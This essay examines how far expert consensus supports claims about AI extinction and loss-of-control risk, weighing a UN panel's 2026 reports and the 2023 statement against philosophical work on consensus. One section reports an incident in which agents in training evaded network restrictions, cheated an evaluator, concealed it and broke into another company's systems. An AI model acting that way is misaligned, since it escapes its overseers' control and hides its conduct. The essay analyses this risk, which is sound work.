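The July report does not mention human extinction. The panel's chairs went further in its announcement (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa said that the risks "to our species" were "too high", which is a judgement about both how large the risk is and how much of it people should accept. Bengio kept closer to the text, saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Robert May had also gone beyond the academies' text when he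 announced their 2005 statement, though he was criticising a government's policy.

The panel also made some recommendations in the report, despite its mandate. It wrote that the arrival of agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. These recommendations are mixed in with the findings, whereas the academies put their requests to world leaders in a separate part of their 2005 statement.

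### What "broad consensus" covers

According to the report's disclaimer, its content represents "a broad consensus" among the members, but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The next sentence describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

This arrangement makes sense for a report that covers everything from crop forecasts to cyberattacks, because a specialist in African languages may have no opinion on how to test an AI agent. But it makes it hard to tell how many members support any one finding. Suppose the report had 100 findings and each of the 40 members accepted 95 of them and rejected five, for a total of 200 rejections. If the rejections were spread evenly, 38 members would support each finding. If they all fell on the same ten findings, only 20 members would support each of those.

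The findings about loss of control probably divide the panel most, since AI experts elsewhere disagree so much about it. The panel includes Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, and Bengio, who has warned about extinction for years. The disclaimer would let either of them reject the sentence about catastrophic outcomes.

The panel's members endorsed most of a text that makes many more claims than the 2023 statement, which each signatory endorsed in full. A reader therefore can't tell which of the panel's findings are well supported. The IPCC avoids this problem by attaching a level of confidence or a probability to individual findings. The panel could do the same, or publish the number of members who support each finding.

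### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter paper, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. This summary is based on the paper's web page. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems.

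The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could result from a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. That summer, he said, all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That contrast is slightly overstated, because the agents broke out during training and tests, although the systems they broke into were real.

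Bengio's three conditions are a misaligned goal, the ability to act on it, and an environment that allows it. The break-in at Hugging Face already shows that the agents were able to do it and that their environment let them. Only the first condition adds much, because a misaligned goal would mean that nobody ordered the break-in and that it wasn't a random malfunction.

The panel also described how training might produce such goals. Developers reward a system for scoring well, and the system may learn to get a high score without doing what the developers wanted, or to interfere with the scoring. Nello Cristianini had found this sort of pathway missing from the 2023 statement. The panel presented it as one possible route to loss of control, and other researchers can test each step.

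### Loss of control, and what the panel would not predict

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Because this definition depends on reliability, the fact that people stopped OpenAI's agents doesn't show that they had reliable control of them. The panel made this point about more capable agents in particular.

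The definition also sets no minimum for damage, so it covers both an agent that runs up a large electricity bill before anyone can switch it off and one that takes over a power grid. People could survive a loss of control, so it is not the same as extinction.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control over AI systems or estimate how likely it is or when it might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Both positions are reasonable, but together they are consistent with almost any view of the risk.

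The panel nevertheless drew what it called "a clear conclusion" that because loss of control would be so severe, "risk management requires far greater attention and resources" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*). Like the 2023 statement, this recommends a priority without giving a probability. The argument also needs the premise that the probability isn't negligible, because if severity alone justified spending, governments would have to prepare for every disaster anyone can imagine. The incident somewhat supports that premise, because it shows that real agents can get past their restrictions and conceal what they are doing.

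### Explaining one event and explaining a trend

Climate scientists can divide warming among its causes because the contributions roughly add up. The three conditions behind the break-in work more like the fuel, heat and oxygen that a fire needs, so it makes no sense to assign each one a percentage of the cause.

Researchers could still ask how much each condition mattered. Suppose they reran the tests 1,000 times for each version in a sealed copy of the original environment. These results are made up.

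| Version | Break-ins per 1,000 runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 40 | – |
| Agents trained differently, to remove the misaligned goal | 2 | 95% |
| Less capable agents | 5 | 87.5% |
| Better security | 0 | 100% |

Each reduction is the percentage of break-ins that a single change would have prevented. The reductions add up to 282.5%, so they can't be shares of the blame. Someone who wanted to change how companies train agents and someone who wanted to improve security could both use these results to say that their remedy would have stopped nearly every break-in.

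AI researchers have the advantage of being able to rerun an agent many times, while climate scientists have only one Earth to study. But an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, and outsiders would need OpenAI's permission to run the experiment on OpenAI's models.

A single incident also can't show whether such incidents are becoming more common. The claim about warming rests on more than a century of worldwide readings, including years when nothing remarkable happened, whereas the panel chose this case because it was striking. Bengio said it was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, which is a weaker claim than saying that agents are getting harder to control. To establish a trend, someone would have to count incidents consistently and compare them with how much people use agents. If incidents rose fivefold while use rose tenfold, the rate would have halved.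 The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

### Whether the fault lies with the model or the company

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the model for a company's failure. In their view, the system did exactly what its makers built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, takes away the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules, the agents will find harmful shortcuts. They see this as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent, and ask why the panel picked this case for its first paper. They also criticise the panel as opaque.

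Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but it later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of their group. Tucker and colleagues reply that a model's text reflects what is plausible given its training data and input, so nobody should read intentions into it.

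They are right about "willingly", but the panel's explanation of the incident doesn't depend on agents having minds. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it keeps finding new ways to win when its opponent blocks the old ones. Researchers can check in the same way whether an agent keeps working towards an outcome its developers didn't want.

The panel had already conceded part of this argument. In its press release, it said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and in its note about language it attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Both sides therefore accept that OpenAI's decisions led to the break-in. Tucker and colleagues say the system did what its makers built it to do, whereas the panel calls it misaligned because OpenAI didn't want its agents to break into another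 company. Both descriptions can be true of a system that learned the wrong lesson from its rewards.

Tucker and colleagues disagree with the panel mainly about what to do next. They want companies held liable for the harm they cause, and they accuse the panel of preferring a technical fix. The panel did discuss liability, but it warned that courts would struggle to establish what caused a harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover.

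One advantage of liability, as Tucker and colleagues point out, is that governments could impose it without taking a position on extinction. It would suit incidents like this one, where the victim is a company that can sue, but it suits the worst cases much less well. No firm could pay for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Engineers would also still have to work out how to build an agent that stays under control, though liability would give their employers a reason to find out.

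Tucker and colleagues also quote the panel's statement that some experts consider extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that "[n]o reliable estimate" of the likelihood is available. Tucker and colleagues think this apparently neutral position serves to justify concern about a contested scenario, but it could equally justify ignoring one. The panel's statement seems to describe the evidence accurately, given how far apart the experts' estimates are.

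### How the press reported the panel

According to the panel's web page, the September paper reviews possible options "[r]ather than issuing recommendations". Wright nevertheless reported that the panel had "called for" legally protected channels for whistleblowers, AI-based monitoring of agents and ways to shut a system down in an emergency. A UN News story, republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), also presented the paper as a call for action. Both went further than the web page, but the panel had made that reading easy by writing that risk management "requires" more resources.

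Other journalists took almost the opposite message from the same launch. India's Deccan Chronicle ran an AFP story as *Facts Over Fear* (2026), with a headline about the panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. In China, 陈 (2026) used the AFP story as the basis for *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (roughly, "UN experts refute AI 'doomsday theory'").

Barral and Ressa criticised how people talk about the risk, but neither gave a reason to think extinction impossible. At a UN event on 21 September, after Jacob Coxon's warning earlier that month, Barral said that stirring up fear was not much help and that scientists should invest in understanding the limits of what they know. Ressa said that people had long treated AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about, and that the truth was more complicated. The only person in the Chinese article to give a probability was Nvidia's chief executive,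 Jensen Huang, who put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%.

At the event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can reasonably infer, and said that experts still disagree about the inferences. A newspaper could have used this distinction to report the break-in as known and severe loss of control as an inference.

### The International AI Safety Report

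Five months before the UN panel's first report, more than 100 experts published a similar assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's web page about it, also titled *International AI safety report 2026*.

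Bengio led this report too, and the UN panel cites it repeatedly, so agreement between the two reports shouldn't count as two independent judgements. But they define loss of control differently. The first column of this table relies on Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* and AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which both summarise the Safety Report.

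| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system |
| The present | Systems may show early signs, but can't yet cause a full loss of control | Three risk factors came together in one incident |
| The future | Experts' views of the likelihood vary widely | No estimate of probability or timing |

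The Safety Report's definition is narrower. If an agent escapes for a week before its developers stop it, they may not have had reliable control of it, but it was never permanently beyond everyone's control. The break-in therefore doesn't refute the February finding that AI systems could not yet cause a full loss of control. That finding is among the more informative in either report because a single clear counterexample would overturn it.

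"Vary widely" is a claim about experts, and the surveys of AI researchers support it. "May show early signs" is much vaguer, because "may" could mean a 40% chance or a 95% chance, and the IPCC's scale uses different terms for those.

The UN panel could already use the IPCC's scale for confidence in a finding, although borrowing the IPCC's separate percentages for likelihood might only make guesses look scientific. The panel might have high confidence that AI agents have violated instructions, and low confidence in any claim about how likely a severe loss of control is.

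### What the national academies have published

No national science academy seems to have asserted a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Kearney (2026) lists the US academies' main recent work on AI in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, published three days after the UN panel's paper on the break-in. In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences brought experts together to discuss the responsible use of AI in research. Reports on the future of work and on biotechnology followed in 2025, and a rapid consultation on cybersecurity in 2026. The biotechnology and cybersecurity work bears on catastrophic risk, since AI might help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, but none of the four projects is about extinction or loss of control.

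Britain's Royal Society helped to review the International AI Safety Report. It went further on climate change in 2005, when it endorsed the IPCC's findings.

The academies may be silent because they regard the question as too speculative, or because nobody has asked them to study it. Their silence doesn't show that their members think the risk is negligible. In 2005 the academies had an IPCC finding to adopt, and the UN panel has not yet given them anything comparable on extinction.

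## Whether agreement on a thin statement is worth having

The UN panel at least warned readers that its members did not all accept every finding. Expert committees often give no such warning. In 1956, when the public was worried about fallout from weapons tests, some of America's leading geneticists wrote a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the dangers of atomic radiation. They disagreed seriously about how much radiation was safe. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, describes how concerns about credibility and authority affected the geneticists' choice between reaching a consensus and reporting their differences accurately.

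*When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), by another philosopher, Boaz Miller, summarises two motives that Beatty found. The geneticists feared that physicists would claim to be the experts on radiation safety if the geneticists did not present a united front. They also believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. They admitted in print that they differed over exact figures but insisted that they agreed on the fundamental conclusions, so readers had little idea how much they disagreed.

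Beatty says experts in this position "jointly accept" a text, meaning they agree to let it stand as the group's view. A member can do that without believing the text, just as a minister can defend a cabinet decision he voted against. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Beatty's comparison with parents who set aside their differences about child-rearing and give their children a single piece of advice. Beatty adds that experts with no track record may need to play down their disagreements to win the public's confidence.

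His explanation seems a poor fit for the 2023 statement, even though AI researchers have no track record of predicting extinctions. The Center for AI Safety told reporters why it had left out the details, and some signatories aired their differences within days. They had also signed individually, without meeting as a committee to settle on a common position. Organisers who simply want more names also have a reason to leave out a probability, whatever they think of the public. Still, someone who reads only the statement and the list of signatories will see the names but not the disagreements, much as readers did in 1956.

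### When agreement is evidence

Miller argues that people who can't judge a claim for themselves may believe it because experts agree on it, when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. The experts might instead have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch, or share a bias, or have closed ranks for reasons unrelated to the truth, as the geneticists did.

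Several biases can also lead researchers to the same wrong conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, although bacteria were responsible. According to Miller, the mistake lasted because a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little interest in replacing years of antacids with a single course of antibiotics.

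He proposes three conditions that make such explanations less likely: shared standards, varied evidence and social diversity. A consensus can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Experts need shared standards to know what they are agreeing about. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, where, according to one study, delegates reached consensus partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. Climate scientists who study attribution use the same baseline, the same probability scale and similar statistical methods, so they mean much the same thing when they say that humans likely caused 0.8 to 1.3 °C of warming. Experts don't need to agree on everything. Physicists interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways but use the same equations, and Miller limits their consensus to what the equations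 imply about observations. Similarly, climate scientists can disagree about how much aerosols have cooled the planet and still agree on the total human effect.

The 2023 statement has much weaker shared standards behind it than scientific statements on climate change do. "Extinction" has a clear meaning, but not every signatory believed in the risk. Bruce Schneier, for example, signed without believing in it. The signatories also had no common method for estimating the risk and no shared understanding of what making it a priority would involve.

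Different kinds of evidence should also point to the same conclusion, and the experts should not have ignored evidence that points elsewhere. If a pattern shows up under several types of microscope, it is probably in the sample and not a fault of one instrument. The case for human-caused warming rests on thermometers, ocean temperatures, the pattern of warming and natural archives such as tree rings. Many attribution methods depend on climate models, so these methods are not completely independent of one another. Even so, Mike Hulme accepts in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that attribution researchers agree humans are influencing the climate, although the chapter questions how the IPCC pursues consensus. He contrasts this with questions on which the IPCC has low confidence, such as whether Antarctic ice will add substantially to sea-level rise. A reader therefore has to apply Miller's conditions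 to each claim separately.

The Center cited no evidence in its 2023 sentence. Signatories could have offered some, but it would have concerned different dangers. A test in which an AI system resists being switched off would be evidence about loss of control, and a test in which a chatbot helps a student design a pathogen would be evidence about misuse. Both would support the claim that AI is dangerous in some way, but neither would confirm the specific danger shown by the other.

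Miller's argument for social diversity starts with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Both population studies and chemical studies support this claim. Then someone discovers that tobacco companies helped to fund every study. The evidence is still just as varied, but we can no longer be very confident in it. Miller therefore wants a consensus to include people with different backgrounds and financial interests.

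The claim about warming passes this test fairly well. The American academy signed the 2005 statement while the US government was refusing emissions targets, and by 2019 most economic geologists accepted that humans were the main cause. However, Richard Tol suspects that people who already believe in human-caused warming are more likely to become climate researchers, which counts somewhat against the claim on this test.

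The 2023 statement does best on diversity. Its signatories included academics, company executives, a climate scientist and a constitutional lawyer. However, Miller values diversity largely because people with different backgrounds notice different flaws in the evidence, and a constitutional lawyer is unlikely to find a flaw in an experiment on AI agents. The executives are harder to classify, because some critics thought the warning served their companies' interests.

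How the Center collected the signatures also affects how much the agreement is worth. Miller discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's argument that another person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a thousand people blindly follow a guru, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Miller thinks Goldman undervalues discussion, because people who criticise one another's evidence usually reach better conclusions than they would alone. This is a good defence of climate scientists, who constantly rely on each other's results, but a weaker defence of someone who signed the 2023 statement after seeing friends' names on the list.

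The statement's wording makes Goldman's test even harder to pass, because researchers could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 10%.

None of this shows that the risk is small. Miller stresses that a claim can fail his conditions and still be true, and that the experts may have excellent reasons for believing it. If a claim fails, this means only that the experts' agreement gives other people no additional reason to believe it. A minister who wants to know how large the risk is would learn more from a few signatories' arguments than from the number of signatories.

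### Agreeing on what to do

People often need to agree on what to do before they can agree on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". His first lecture begins with John Stuart Mill's observation that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary aims. For example, one councillor may want a lower speed limit to protect children, another to reduce noise and a third to save fuel, and they can pass it without deciding which reason is best.

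Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices, such as a speed limit, from agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech". He considers the abstract ones crucial to making constitutions. People who disagree about whether free speech protects obscene books can still vote to protect free speech.

"A global priority" is an abstract phrase of this sort. But a constitution usually comes with courts, which decide what free speech means when someone bans a book. Governments never committed to treating extinction from AI as a priority, and no court or other body can rule that they have failed to do so. *Pacing the Frontier* is somewhat closer to the speed limit, because its signatories asked a particular government to support a particular kind of work, whatever their reasons.

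The Center defended the statement as a way to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried, which is valuable even if they are worried about different things. The list created common knowledge of who had signed and, for most of the names, probably of who was worried. It could not create common knowledge that Schneier feared extinction, because he did not, and nobody can know something that isn't true.

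Both defences are about practical agreement. The councillors' votes are not evidence that a lower limit will reduce noise, and they don't need to be. The common knowledge that the Center wanted is mainly about researchers and only indirectly about AI. If most sailors fear a strait they have sailed through, that is good evidence that it is dangerous. AI researchers' experience of building AI systems counts for something, but they have no experience of systems that could kill everyone.

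Practical agreement can still help science. If David Krueger was right that the subject was taboo, some researchers may have avoided studying it. Once they can discuss it openly, they can collect evidence and criticise each other's work. In this way the statement, though not itself a scientific consensus, might eventually help them reach one, either that the risk is large or that it is negligible.

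### Three experts with three different fears

Suppose a government asks three experts how AI might cause human extinction. Ana fears that terrorists will misuse it, Ben that humans will lose control of it, and Chloe that it will start a war. Each thinks that only the danger they named deserves priority.

| | Misuse deserves priority | Loss of control deserves priority | War deserves priority | Some route deserves priority |
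|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The majority rejects every route but accepts that some route deserves priority. Each expert is consistent, yet nobody could hold all four majority views without contradiction. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the "discursive dilemma". They had already proved that no way of combining people's judgements can always give consistent answers and also meet a few modest conditions, including giving everyone's opinion equal weight, deciding each claim by the same rule and reaching a verdict on every claim.

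The three experts can avoid the contradiction, but only by giving something up. If they vote on the three routes and work out the conclusion from the results, they have to announce that no route deserves priority, which all three believe is false. They could instead accept or reject a claim only when they are unanimous. They would then agree that some route deserves priority but not say which, leaving three of the four questions unanswered. The Center did something similar when it looked for a sentence that everyone could sign.

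A policymaker who knows only that all three experts accept "some route deserves priority" can infer that each of them wants the government to do something, but not that all three would support any particular programme. Ana might welcome money for screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but Ben and Chloe would want to spend it on something else. If the government divided $90 million equally between the routes, each expert would think $60 million was going to the wrong routes.

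The policymaker might also take the unanimous answer as evidence that at least one route deserves priority. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the experts said about each route. Suppose each route starts with a 50% chance of deserving priority, independently of the others. Suppose also that each expert judges any given route correctly 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

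A "yes" from one of these experts multiplies the odds that a route deserves priority by four, and a "no" divides them by four. Each route received one "yes" and two "no"s, so its odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of the three deserves priority is therefore

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

or about 49%. The table compares this with what the policymaker would calculate from other information.

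| What the policymaker knows | Chance that at least one route deserves priority |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the experts | 87.5% |
| All three accept "some route deserves priority" | 98% |
| Each accepts one route and rejects the other two | 49% |
| The same, but each expert understands only their own route | 99% |

The unanimous answer alone makes the policymaker more confident that some route deserves priority, because if none did, all three experts would accept the thin claim only about 12% of the time. Learning which routes the experts accept and reject then cuts that estimate by half, to well below the initial 50%. That starting point is arbitrary, but with a lower one the full answers would still make the policymaker less confident than before asking.

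The last row shows how much the result depends on the rejections. If Ana knows a great deal about terrorism and nothing about war, the policymaker should ignore her "no" on war. Each route then has an 80% chance of deserving priority, and at least one almost certainly does.

The real signatories probably don't reject each other's fears as firmly as these three do, and many worry about several routes. The 2023 statement may therefore be closer to the last row than to the one above it. But a policymaker can't learn this from the signatures, and would have to ask the signatories what they think of the other routes and how much they know about them.

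### What precise claims can leave out

Asking experts to agree on something more precise has drawbacks too. In September 2007, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that governments now needed "a full exploration of uncertainty" from the IPCC more than they needed consensus. They thought the IPCC's numerical estimates had focused policymakers on the expected outcomes, and that consensus might exclude or play down the more extreme ones.

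Their main example was sea-level rise. The philosopher Haixin Dang explains in *Minority Reports* (2023) that scientists working on the IPCC's 2007 report could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to the rise, so they left it out. She adds that the sea later rose well above the projections.

India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises a letter disputing this criticism. The letter called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Hulme attributes the controversy to uncertainties in different ways of modelling the ice.

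A made-up case shows why the omission could matter. Three scientists agree that the sea will rise by 30 cm as its water warms and expands, but they expect melting ice to add another 5, 20 and 100 cm respectively. If they publish only the 30 cm figure, which is precise and which all three think is correct, a town might build a 60 cm wall. The wall would be high enough on the first two estimates, but on the third the sea would rise 70 cm above it.

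This is a problem for anyone who wants a consensus about extinction, because extinction is the extreme outcome. A committee that keeps only the claims all its members can quantify might never mention it. The UN panel's July 2026 report did not mention it, though the panel may have thought it had too little evidence. The 2023 statement avoided the problem by mentioning extinction without giving numbers.

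Committees can include the numbers and the disagreements. Dang recommends that scientists who can't reach a consensus publish a minority report alongside the majority's. She compares this with the US Supreme Court, where judges can publish a dissent if they reject a ruling, or a concurring opinion if they accept it for different reasons. Ana, Ben and Chloe could likewise all sign "some route deserves priority" and each add a page explaining which route they mean and why they reject the others. The policymaker would then know to ask whether those rejections were well informed.

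Experts may not dissent even when the rules allow it. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran expert panels on medical questions and allowed their members to write minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 reports, but members wrote a minority report only three times. Hulme notes that the IPCC's rules also allow formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but that scientists and governments rarely use them. The panels may have agreed, or their members may have been reluctant to disagree openly.

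Even an unused right to dissent can be useful. Dang describes a psychology project in which 21 laboratories tested whether smiling makes people happier. The organisers recruited both supporters and critics of the idea and promised to publish any serious dissent. Nobody needed to write a dissent, because the researchers could describe their remaining disagreements in the main paper. The organisers reported that the promise had reassured researchers that they would get credit for their work even if they disagreed with the result.

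Publishing disagreements may also make the public less willing to act. Dang cites research finding that even modest scientific dissent reduces support for environmental policies. Organisers of a statement on AI might reasonably worry about the same effect, but if they leave out the disagreements for that reason, they are making the same choice for the public as the geneticists did in 1956.
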